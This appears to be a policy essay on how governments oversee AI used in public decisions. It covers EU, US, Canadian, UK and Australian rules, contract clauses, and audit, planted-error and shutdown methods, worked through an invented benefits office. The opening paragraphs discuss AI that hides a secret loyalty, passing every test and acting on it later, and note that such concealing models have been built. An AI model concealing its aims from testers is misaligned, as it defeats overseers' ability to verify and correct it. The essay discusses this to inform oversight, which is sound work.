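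Such a test can find only what its designers thought to look for. Forethought warns of AI with a secret loyalty, which would behave well in every test and act on that loyalty later. Researchers have already built simple models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. A model's own explanations cannot rule this out because they may be inaccurate.

Researchers would need to examine the model's internal workings, and Caputo treats reliable verification of this kind as a more speculative hope than the rest of his plan. If it worked, overseers could inspect an AI's motives directly, which no court can do with a human official. Until then, AI is easier to test for known faults than an official is, but it is not clear that it is easier to trust.

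Kulveit and colleagues expect that human review of complex government systems may itself come to depend on AI. This is a problem because a court, an agency and the citizen suing the agency may all miss the same error if they use the same model.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that existing law cannot control autonomous AI. He says law sorts conduct into legal and illegal and punishes people who do wrong, but an AI system is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment. He thinks authoritarian states will be no better than democracies at holding AI systems to account. His example of agents that run on a blockchain and manage their own money is a hard case because it may be unclear whom to sue.

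Responsibility is much easier to assign when the AI belongs to a government. In the humanities case, the judge held the government responsible without having to decide what kind of thing ChatGPT is. Veitch is more convincing when he says that AI becomes harder to withdraw as governments build it into their basic functions.

### Elections, courts and the way back

Caputo's proposals assume that a government that loses in court will obey the ruling. The humanities grantees won, but a judgment has no effect unless someone carries it out. If AI systems do that work, whether they carry out the judgment depends on how their designers ranked the court's order against the president's. Forethought imagines military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

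Training AI to always obey the courts is risky too. If a supreme court announced that it held all the powers of government, soldiers would probably ignore it, but an AI that deferred completely to judges would obey.

Elections have a similar limit. Voting out a government that has automated too much only helps if the next one can run the state differently. Yao compares reliance on AI with the way citizens have always delegated lawmaking to representatives, which is democratic as long as people can understand, criticise and replace them. Yao adds that the alternatives to a system tend to disappear gradually, and that a right to refuse the system means little if refusing brings delay or worse service.

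How much can still go wrong before voters react depends on the step. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Step | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|
| AI drafts and officials decide | Another tool, or slower work for a while |
| AI decides most cases and most officials have left | Years of hiring and training |
| Most tax revenue comes from AI companies | A different economy, or new leverage over those companies |
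| AI staffs the police and army under one person's command | The consent of that person |

A new government could undo the first two steps with enough money and time, though the loss of experienced staff might make this slow. In the third, the companies would have a lot of bargaining power. Undoing the last would require the agreement of the person who gains most by refusing. There is therefore a much stronger case for keeping people in the security forces than for keeping them on routine letters, even if AI does both jobs well.

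Kulveit and colleagues doubt that countries will stop at the earlier steps, because those that automate less may fall behind economically and militarily. They regard mandatory human oversight and limits on AI as useful stopgaps, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Their argument about falling behind is strongest for armies, which compete directly with their rivals. A country that kept more people in its benefit offices than its neighbour would spend more on administration, but voters could decide that this was worthwhile.

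## What do laws require, and are they followed?

Most rules on public-sector AI demand some mix of the same six things: notice that a machine was involved, reasons for the result, review by a person, an assessment before use, an entry in a public register, and a way to appeal. They differ more in which systems they cover. (Courts have separate rules for lawyers and judges, described earlier.)

| Rule | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Prior assessment | Public register | Appeal |
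|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes | On request | On request | Yes | No | Right to contest |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes | On request | Trained overseers | Yes | Yes, but not public for police and migration | Complaint to a regulator |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No general duty | No general duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where appropriate |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Yes | For higher-risk decisions | Yes | Assessments published | Office must explain how to challenge |
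| UK data law and register | Yes | Information about the decision | On request | Yes | Central government | Right to contest |
| Australian privacy law and policy | In privacy policies, from 10 December 2026 | General law only | No general duty | By policy | Agency statements only | General law only |

The rules also differ in how they can be enforced. A person can go to court over a breach of EU or UK data law. The American memorandum and the Canadian directive are instructions from the centre of government to its departments, so an official who ignores them mostly answers to other officials.

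### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. An office could try to avoid this by having a person sign every decision. The leading ruling on that tactic is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

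A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court disagreed and gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include calculating a score. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. It held that because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the result, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

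The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an automated decision can be unlawful even if the person affected never objects. The three exceptions are consent, a contract that requires the decision, and a law that authorises it with suitable safeguards. Governments can use the third more easily than companies can, because they can ask parliament to pass the law. But the court said such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, it added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

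Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice, since the ruling gives no percentage. The question soon arose in the public sector, where Austria's employment service had built a model that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Its advisers made the final decision on what help each person got. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA reasoning. It did not treat the advisers' power to disagree as enough to settle the matter, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine how far the model determined what they did.

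### What the AI Act adds, and when

Annex III of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists "high-risk" uses, including systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits and systems that help judges research the law or apply it to facts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The later date of 2 August 2028 is for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it does not apply to an ordinary benefits or court system.

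Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the office using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The office must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Before using the system, a public body must assess under Article 27 who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, and send the results to a regulator.

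These duties match much of what the experiments on reviewers suggest, especially the need for authority to disagree. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an office could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still approve most of the system's mistakes.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act exempts a listed system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt, so a benefit office could not use this exemption for a model that scores claimants for fraud. A language model that summarises asylum interviews is more likely to qualify, even though an omission in a summary could decide a case.

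The supplier makes the first judgement about whether its own product is exempt. It must register the system and write down its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, keeps this registration but simplifies it. It also weakens the duty on training, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and need only take measures to support their learning.

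Another change could make it easier for an office to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. Such a check may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR tightly restricts. The European Union now allows more organisations, including those that use high-risk systems, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An office with a model like the Dutch tax office's, which used nationality to pick out parents, could now use sensitive data to discover that it was discriminating.

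High-risk systems that public authorities were already using have a later deadline, which the Act as passed in 2024 set at August 2030. Cuatrecasas reports that the 2026 amendment clarified which existing systems qualify for this grace period. An agency that installs a system shortly before the deadline for new systems may therefore gain more than two years to comply.

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met its basic requirements. In 2024, it counted 433 AI systems in use or on trial at 70 public organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and about 5% were in the public algorithm register. Registration was voluntary and most of the EU AI Act's duties did not yet apply, so these figures indicate how ready the organisations were for the Act, not whether they had breached it.

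### The American memorandum

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which OMB, the White House budget office, issued on 3 April 2025. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a route to appeal, and consultation with users and the public. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. The memorandum dropped its Biden-era predecessor's requirement to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. This weakens the right to appeal, because people who do not know AI was involved cannot point to its mistakes.

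An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must explain the waiver in writing, report it to OMB and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. This is a reasonable way to handle emergencies, but none of the practices apply if the agency decides that the system is not high-impact.

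The 2025 inventory suggests that agencies fairly often decide that a use they had presumed to be high-impact is not. For every four uses that kept the high-impact label, about one lost it. Some of those judgements must have been right. Most of the deployed high-impact uses also lacked some of the required risk information, but the inventory predates the deadline, so agencies may have filled some of the gaps since. A missing entry also does not prove that a system is unsafe, because someone may have done the test without reporting it.

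Agencies have been late to comply with AI requirements before. Stanford researchers studied 45 requirements from two of President Trump's first-term orders on AI and a 2020 law. Using public information, they could verify government compliance with fewer than 40% of them. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had not published an inventory of their AI uses, even though some of them were demonstrably using machine learning.

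### Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. A department answers a long questionnaire about the system, and the resulting impact score places the system in one of four levels. A person has to make the final decision at the two higher levels, while the system may decide without a person at the two lower ones.

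The scoring rewards precautions. A score of 51% to 75% puts a system at level three, where a person must make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards gets a 15% deduction, which drops a system that scores 55% to level two, where that requirement no longer applies. The deduction encourages departments to test their systems and consult experts. But departments report their safeguards themselves, so their promises can remove the requirement for a human decision, which is the most visible safeguard.

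Departments have to publish these assessments, but by spring 2024 they had published fewer than two dozen. By then, researchers at Western University in Ontario had counted about 300 past and present federal uses of AI and automation. Many of these would not have needed an assessment, because they made no decisions about people or predated the directive. Even so, the gap was wide enough that outsiders could not tell whether departments were complying. In late 2025, the government published a register of more than 400 systems, which makes compliance easier to investigate.

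The United Kingdom inherited the EU's Article 22 ban on purely automated decisions with significant effects, which had listed exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the ban and generally permits these decisions if people are told about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. A decision counts as purely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". This is a better test than whether someone clicked "approve", but much depends on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful".

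Since February 2024, British central government departments have had to describe their more influential algorithms in a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. The duty comes from government policy, not statute, so no one can sue a department just for failing to publish a record.

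Australia had good reason to move faster after Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, organisations under its Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate and what personal information they use. The duty covers software that does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision, so it applies even if an official signs off. But Mia, the invented claimant whose income was averaged, would not learn from a general privacy policy that a formula produced her debt.

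Two official findings suggest that Australian agencies still struggle to follow existing rules. In 2025, the auditor-general reported that the tax office had not completed ethics assessments for 74% of the AI models it was using. The same year, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. Like Robodebt, this failure involved software that applied fixed rules, not machine learning.

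AI agents could make such failures harder to trace. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not what legal authority it acted under. They are promoting their own registration scheme as the answer. Governments face this problem whatever the merits of the scheme, because an official's power to cancel a benefit comes from a statute, and access to a computer system does not confer it.

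### How "advisory" systems escape

In each of these countries, an office can avoid some or all of the duties by describing a system as advice, even if staff nearly always follow it. The American test is whether the output is the "principal basis" of a decision, and European rules exempt preparatory work. A court may also look only at the official's part. In a 2023 case about a refused work permit, Canada's Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but held that a visa officer had made the decision. It judged whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

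This approach makes sense. A good decision does not become bad because software helped, and an applicant can still win if the reasons given for the decision are poor. Its weakness is that a court looking at one file cannot see that the software sorted ten thousand others in the same way.

Wider definitions help only if agencies apply them honestly. California law requires an inventory of every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or plan to use, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025). The law covers systems that assist decisions as well as those that make them. The news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that about 200 state bodies had answered the first survey and none had declared a high-risk system. Yet California's prisons use scores that estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2020, the state's unemployment office used a company's fraud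 scores to stop payments on 1.1 million claims, and at least 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

Officials may agree with a model because they defer to it or because they would have made the same decision without it. Suppose a model recommends refusing 100 claims and officials refuse 98 of them. If they would have refused 95 without seeing the recommendation, the model changed very little, but if they would have refused only 60, it caused 38 refusals. An office can measure the model's effect by having some officials decide a random sample of cases without the recommendation. None of the rules above clearly requires this test, although it would answer the question that the SCHUFA ruling left open. Until an office has run the test, a high rate of agreement is a good reason to treat the system as a decision-maker.

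### Disclosing AI in rulemaking

Most of these duties concern decisions about individuals. They do not clearly cover the use of a model to draft a regulation or sort public comments on it, even though the regulation may bind millions of people. In the United States, the question is whether the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 already requires agencies to disclose such use.

Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that the law may require agencies to disclose their use of AI in rulemaking. Agencies already have to disclose the technical studies, data and computer models behind a rule. An agency that relied on a language model might therefore have to explain what it used the model for, how it prompted it, and how staff checked the answers. Skerry works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking and supports disclosure as a second-best option.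 The argument is stronger if the agency used the language model to weigh evidence than if it used it to edit prose, because weighing evidence affects the substance of the rule, as a computer model used to set a pollution limit does, while editing is closer to spellchecking.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, has so far said only that they "might prioritize transparency", so outsiders have to guess whether an agency has used AI. Skerry reports that the National Student Legal Defense Network has alleged in a lawsuit that the Department of Education appeared to use AI to review and answer public comments. If the department had been required to say whether it did, the court could go straight to whether the answers were adequate.

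Disclosure also has drawbacks. If every use of a chatbot gives opponents another ground to sue, careful agencies will avoid useful tools, while careless ones will use them without disclosing it. A narrower duty would cover only cases where a model selected evidence, sorted comments or drafted the agency's reasons. But Skerry also cites a deeper objection from Tara Aida, a writer on administrative law. The 1946 Act treats written answers as a sign that officials engaged with the comments, and language models have made those answers easy to produce. Readers of a disclosure statement would learn that a model wrote the reply, but not whether any official had thought about the comment.

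### California's proposed limit

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that legislators could still use AI for research, and to compare and summarise laws. Any law made in breach of the ban would be invalid. The amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both houses and then voters' approval.

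The proposal is narrower than the headline suggests, since Krell does not want to ban AI from drafting altogether. But it is hard to decide when assistance becomes replacement. If a member asks a model for three definitions of "small business" and chooses one, most people would call that a human decision. If the member never notices that the bill contains a definition, most would call it the machine's. Probably the most common case is in between, where the member reads the only definition the model offers and accepts it. Krell did not explain to NPR who would decide such cases or how. Ryan Calo, the law professor quoted earlier, said that a rule of this kind has to be precise about what it forbids and to whom.

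Invalidating a law because a chatbot wrote part of it is also a severe penalty. Suppose a law has protected 50,000 tenants from eviction for two years, and a landlord then discovers that a chatbot wrote the key clause. If a court strikes down the clause, the tenants lose their protection because of something a legislator's assistant did. Anyone who dislikes a law would also have a reason to demand its drafting history, which could lead staff to stop keeping one. A duty to record how AI was used would be less harmful, but also less effective at keeping legislators thinking for themselves.

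The amendment would also do little about drafts written by other people. Legal experts told NPR that lobbyists often write bills that legislators adopt with few changes. A legislator who introduces a lobbyist's text unread has given up as much judgement as one who introduces a chatbot's text unread. But a lobbyist, unlike a chatbot, has a client, and voters can at least find out about that client's interests.

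### The case against stricter rules

Rules that require proof of safety before use can block good systems as well as bad ones. Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* compares mandatory assessments to the reviews of American building projects, where a project is in effect "presumed guilty" until proven innocent. The EU has accepted part of this criticism. It postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards were late and, according to the amending regulation, compliance was more burdensome than expected.

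Officials working without AI also make mistakes. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers with a good chatbot gave far more correct answers than those without one. If such a tool is held back for a six-month assessment, caseworkers will give worse answers during those months. The law professor Cary Coglianese told NPR that AI could also reduce human mistakes and prejudice in legislation.

The more bad systems an assessment stops, the more delay it justifies. In an invented example, an office makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 5% wrong. A good tool would cut this to 3%, so delaying it by six months causes 1,200 avoidable errors. A bad tool would raise the error rate to 20% and cause 36,000 extra errors if it ran for two years. An assessment that caught every bad tool would be worth the delay if more than about 1 tool in 31 were bad. If it caught only half of them, more than about 1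 in 16 would have to be bad. The example shows why it is reasonable to demand more of a system that can run up large debts for years than of one that helps staff look up a rule.

Critics can also argue that officials might have ignored another legal duty, since Robodebt was unlawful from the start and the officials responsible had legal advice that it was. This is a good argument against rules that an agency can satisfy by filling in a form for its own files. It is weaker against a duty to publish, because the government lawyers' advice in 2014 could have stopped the scheme if anyone outside the department had known about it.

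Regulators can reduce the delay by letting an office test a system on a small scale while the assessment continues. The American memorandum allows this for limited pilots, which do not have to meet all the minimum practices. Pilots may become permanent, so the exemption needs an end date that somebody enforces.

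## How can an institution stay able to check, correct and stop its systems?

Few laws on public-sector AI specify how many files an office should check, how it should find everyone harmed by a fault, or how it should practise working without the system. Airports, hospitals and statisticians have worked on similar problems for decades, and public offices can borrow their methods. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from those fields, because hardly any government has published results from applying them to AI.

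Eastmoor, an invented benefits office, shows how the methods fit together and what they require. It receives 480 claims a day and has 40 officials, who each decide 12. It wants to buy a system in which a language model drafts a decision on each claim and an official corrects or approves the draft. The supplier expects each official to decide 20 claims a day this way, which would let 24 officials do the work of 40.

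### Terms to secure before signing

Eastmoor has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. In Memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), OMB tells US agencies to use that power to avoid lock-in, for example through terms on moving data and models to another supplier. GSA, the government's purchasing agency, has since written a standard contract clause for AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to let agencies export all their data, including conversations and uploaded documents, in an open format. The export had to be complete enough for another system to rebuild the links between records. Eastmoor should test the export during the trial period by loading a month of claims into a different system, which takes a technician a few days.

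GSA revised the clause twice, and the final version took effect on 19 October 2026, before formal rulemaking. Zava (2026) reviews the clause's terms in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* and recommends that private buyers copy several of them.

| Subject | What the supplier must do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days (15 for a minor version) | Only "reasonable efforts" |
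| Change that makes answers worse or weakens safeguards | Notify the agency within seven days | The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, which may already be live |
| Testing | Help the agency run its own automated tests on the live system | Only "best efforts" |
| Steps an AI agent takes | Provide a summary of the steps and sources it recorded | Does not show how the model actually reasoned |
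| End of contract | Delete the agency's data and customised models, and document this | May destroy records the agency needs |

A supplier that resells another company's model has weaker duties. If that company retires the model, the reseller only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement. Such retirements are routine. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model StateChat had used before the ban, on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its tool for evaluating models to shut down the same day, so an office that kept its tests there would have had to rebuild them while its model was changing.

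### What suppliers object to

At a public meeting in July, a Palantir lawyer called the deadlines for reporting changes "unworkable" for companies that sell software as an online service. She warned that if the big model developers refused GSA's terms, agencies might have to buy outside its contracts, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026).

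The most detailed objections are in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government. The coalition argued that most of these companies use or build on someone else's model and cannot make its developer disclose how it works. It also argued that contractors whose staff use chatbots as everyday tools would have to log every use. It quoted M-25-22 against GSA, because the memorandum also tells agencies to set clear requirements that make it easy for suppliers to offer the latest AI.

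The point about control is a good one, and GSA partly accepted it by softening several duties to "best efforts". But Eastmoor still bears the risk if its supplier cannot meet those duties, so it should ask who controls the model and plan for the supplier failing to keep its promises. The objection to logging is weaker for a system like Eastmoor's, because the software can record each claim automatically.

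If the government ends a contract because the supplier failed to comply, GSA also limits the supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system to 25% of the order (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). If Eastmoor had such a clause in a $400,000 order and spent $250,000 on removing the system, it could recover at most $100,000.

The right to test has a drawback too. It covers "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use this vague phrase to reject a supplier for its opinions (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). An office can reduce that danger by publishing what it tests for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) warned that the first draft could limit competition and raise the government's costs. It is too early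 to know whether the final clause has done either.

### Testing people and AI on the same claims

Before Eastmoor uses the system on real claims, it picks 500 old claims at random and has each one decided three times: by an official working alone, by the model alone, and by an official with the model's draft. No official sees the same claim twice. Two senior officials then examine every claim on which the answers differ, without knowing where each answer came from. They also examine 50 claims on which all three answers agree, because all three could be wrong.

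| Who decided | Wrong decisions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Official alone | 20 (4%) |
| Model alone | 15 (3%) |
| Official with the model's draft | 5 (1%) |

The last row matters most because it shows officials and the model working together, as they will in the office. Testing the model against officials would have shown only a small difference, and would not have shown whether the two do better together. They may not, since the Los Angeles caseworkers often rejected good advice. The test takes about 650 hours, or four months' work for one person.

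Governments have run some tests like this, including the Scottish trial of Consult and the observed Copilot sessions at the UK's business department, but neither covered decisions on benefit claims.

Eastmoor can reuse the 500 claims whenever the supplier changes the model. If a new version answers 30 of them differently, a senior official can examine those in 20 hours, well within the 15 days the GSA clause allows for a minor version. For buyers who have no tests of their own, Zava says, "an evaluation window is just a countdown". The set needs new claims when the law changes, and Eastmoor should not give the answers to the supplier, who could tune the model to them.

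### What a clean sample proves

Once the system is running, the office needs to check a random sample of finished decisions. Suppose an auditor checks 300 and finds no errors. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make that chance even smaller. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%.

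Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of files checked. The limit can still allow many errors, since an error rate of 1% in an agency that makes a million decisions a year means 10,000 wrong decisions.

| Files checked, no errors found | True error rate could be up to | Wrong decisions in a million | Checking time at 40 minutes a file |
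|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 200 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 hours |

The rule holds only if the auditor notices every error in the sample. An auditor who notices half of them can conclude only that the error rate is below 2%. The sample also has to come from all decisions, including those nobody complained about.

Even a proper sample can miss a fault that affects a small group. If 2% of claimants have irregular earnings, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. The system could be wrong in 39% of their cases and still have a 5% chance of getting all six right. An office that wants to catch a fault like Robodebt's has to draw a separate sample from each group at risk.

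Random audits are among the few methods in this section with a long record in benefits work. US states regularly review random samples of SNAP cases, and federal reviewers recheck some of them. The results show how often payments are wrong, regardless of whether software, an official or the claimant caused the error.

Eastmoor audits 300 claims a month and spreads the work among all its officials. Each re-decides a few claims from the original documents, without seeing the model's draft or the outcome. The audit produces around 15 disagreements a month, mostly because officials working alone get about 4% of claims wrong. A senior official examines the disagreements and finds that the original decision was wrong in three of them on average. Using ordinary officials makes the audit noisier than using experts would, but it gives all of them regular practice at deciding claims without AI. The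 whole audit takes about 2,500 hours a year.

### Planting errors

An audit shows how many errors get past the reviewers, but not how many they face. To find out what share they catch, an office can plant errors in the work they review. Airports in many countries test luggage screeners this way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that it was a test.

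Planted errors may also keep people alert. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Finding a wrong date in a benefit claim is a different task, and no benefits office appears to have published results from planting errors.

Suppose Eastmoor plants 200 wrong drafts among the 10,000 real ones it handles in a month, and its officials catch 130 of the planted drafts, or 65%. In the same month, they correct 195 of the model's genuine errors. If they notice genuine errors as often as planted ones, 195 is 65% of the total, so the model made about 300 errors and about 105 went out uncorrected.

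The monthly audit can test that assumption. An error rate of about 1% among finished decisions would fit the estimate of 105, but a rate of 3% would probably mean that genuine errors are harder to notice than planted ones. The best errors to plant are therefore real ones from earlier audits.

The software must hold every planted case so that no claimant receives a false letter. Officials should know that some cases are planted. Managers should not use the results to rank them, since 200 errors among 30 officials is fewer than seven each. If Eastmoor does this four times a year, preparing and reviewing the planted cases takes roughly 500 hours.

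### Finding everyone a fault has harmed

Suppose Eastmoor's auditors find that the model read a weekly wage as a monthly one because the claimant had sent a photograph of a payslip. The version responsible has been running for six months and has handled 60,000 claims. If the office recorded which version drafted each decision and the documents that version received, it can find the 3,100 claims that included a photographed payslip. Checking those by hand takes about 2,100 hours, or a year's work for one person. Without the records, the office would have to check all 60,000 by hand, which would take 20 people a year.

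A useful record includes the documents as they were at the time, the model version, its instructions, the draft, and any changes the official made, with the reasons for them. The system-wide documentation that Caputo proposes takes less work per decision, because one evaluation of a system can serve many decisions. That documentation would show that Eastmoor had tested the version, but only the records of individual claims can show whom the version harmed.

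Storing the records costs little, but they contain sensitive information that the office has to protect. The office should keep them for as long as it can reclaim money or a claimant can appeal, which may be far longer than the six months the EU's AI Act requires. It also has to copy them out before the contract ends, because under a clause like GSA's the supplier would otherwise delete them along with everything else.

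Once it has the list, Eastmoor should stop collecting any debts that may have resulted from the fault, and pay people what it owes them without waiting for them to apply. Australia refunded Robodebt debts in bulk this way.

Appeals can reveal such faults earlier. The person who hears the appeal needs the original documents and the power to replace the decision. If they can only send it back, the claimant has to wait for the same software to decide again. When a claimant wins, Eastmoor records what caused the error and searches for other claims with the same cause. When Australia's tribunal rejected income averaging, nobody had to search for other affected claims.

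### Deciding in advance when to stop

One named person at Eastmoor can halt the system without asking permission, and a deputy can when that person is away. Neither should be responsible for the savings the system was supposed to deliver, because expected savings helped keep Robodebt going.

Deciding whether to stop a system is easier with a threshold set in advance. Eastmoor expects three errors in its monthly sample of 300 and halts the system if it finds eight or more. At the usual error rate of 1%, chance alone would produce that many about once in seven years. If the rate rose to 4%, the first month's audit would have a 91% chance of triggering the halt. A threshold of six would raise that chance to 98%, but would also stop a system with the usual error rate about once a year. The lower threshold is better for a system that cuts off people's payments, and the higher one for a system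 whose mistakes are easy to correct.

The office also needs a contractual right to stop a system. Will reports that the June draft of GSA's clause let agencies suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, and that the final version lets them do so at any time. In finance, Singapore's proposed guidelines would require firms to have an override or "kill switch" for high-risk uses, monitor continuously for declining performance, and secure audit rights from suppliers, according to CNPLaw's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions*.

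### Rehearsing without AI

A right to stop the system is of little use if the office cannot work without it. Eastmoor therefore has to decide how many officials to keep. The table assumes that they still decide 12 claims a day by hand.

| Officials kept | Claims a day with AI | Claims a day by hand | Backlog after ten working days without AI | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 480 | 288 | 1,920 | Never, without extra help |
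| 30 | 600 | 360 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 36 | 720 | 432 | 480 | 2 |

With 24 officials, the office could only just keep up with new claims when everything works and would have no spare time to clear a backlog, so it employs 30. During an outage, those 30 can decide 360 claims a day, which is enough to deal first with people who have no other income.

Once a year, Eastmoor turns the system off for two days. It also turns off the AI features in its other software, since staff may be relying on them without realising it. Officials decide real claims, along with a few old ones whose correct outcomes are known, so that the office can measure accuracy as well as speed. The drill delays 240 claims, which take two more days to clear.

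Evidence is lacking that government offices can check, correct and stop their AI systems, but hospitals have long had to plan for failures of their electronic records. Larsen and colleagues (2018) studied 76 patient safety reports connected with such failures. In nearly half, staff had not followed the backup procedure or did not have one. The reports show that a written plan is not enough, though they cover only cases where something went wrong and so cannot be used to estimate how often hospitals cope well.

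A study of airline pilots suggests which skills officials need to practise. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots in a simulator and turned off some of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. Benefits officials may likewise remember how to write a decision letter but struggle to work out what a claimant is entitled to. Eastmoor's monthly audit gives each official nearly a day of practice at working out entitlements, though nobody knows how much is enough.

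An office can also keep an open-weight model in reserve if it tests that model separately. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 230 companies argued that such models help users avoid lock-in to one provider. A US agency also has to check where the model comes from, because GSA's first draft banned foreign AI outright. Under the final clause, prime contractors don't have to pass foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights. This exception doesn't cover models that publish only their weights. Even with a reserve model, Eastmoor would still need the drill, because a court order might stop it from using any model.

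### What a small council can afford

Based on the supplier's figures, Eastmoor could save 16 posts. However, it keeps six more officials than the minimum so that it can stop the system and recover, and checking takes nearly 3,700 hours in the first year, or about two posts. It therefore saves eight posts, half of the original estimate. Different assumptions would give a different fraction, but an office that budgets for the full saving has no money left for these methods.

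Small offices are at a disadvantage because a useful sample has to be almost as large for a small caseload as for a large one. A check of 300 files reveals almost as much about five million decisions as about 5,000, so a national agency spends far less per decision on checking.

| Method | Small council | National agency |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Share one with other councils | Run its own for every major version |
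| Random audit | 100 files a year, enough to show a rate below about 3% if all are correct | Separate samples of 300 or more for each group at risk |
| Planted errors | Too few cases to measure a catch rate well | Several times a year |
| Records of each claim | Yes, as a condition of purchase | Yes, with staff who can search them |
| Person who can stop the system | Yes | Yes, with cover at all hours |
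| Drill without AI | One day a year | One region at a time |
| Open-weight model in reserve | Only through a shared service | Yes, for urgent work |

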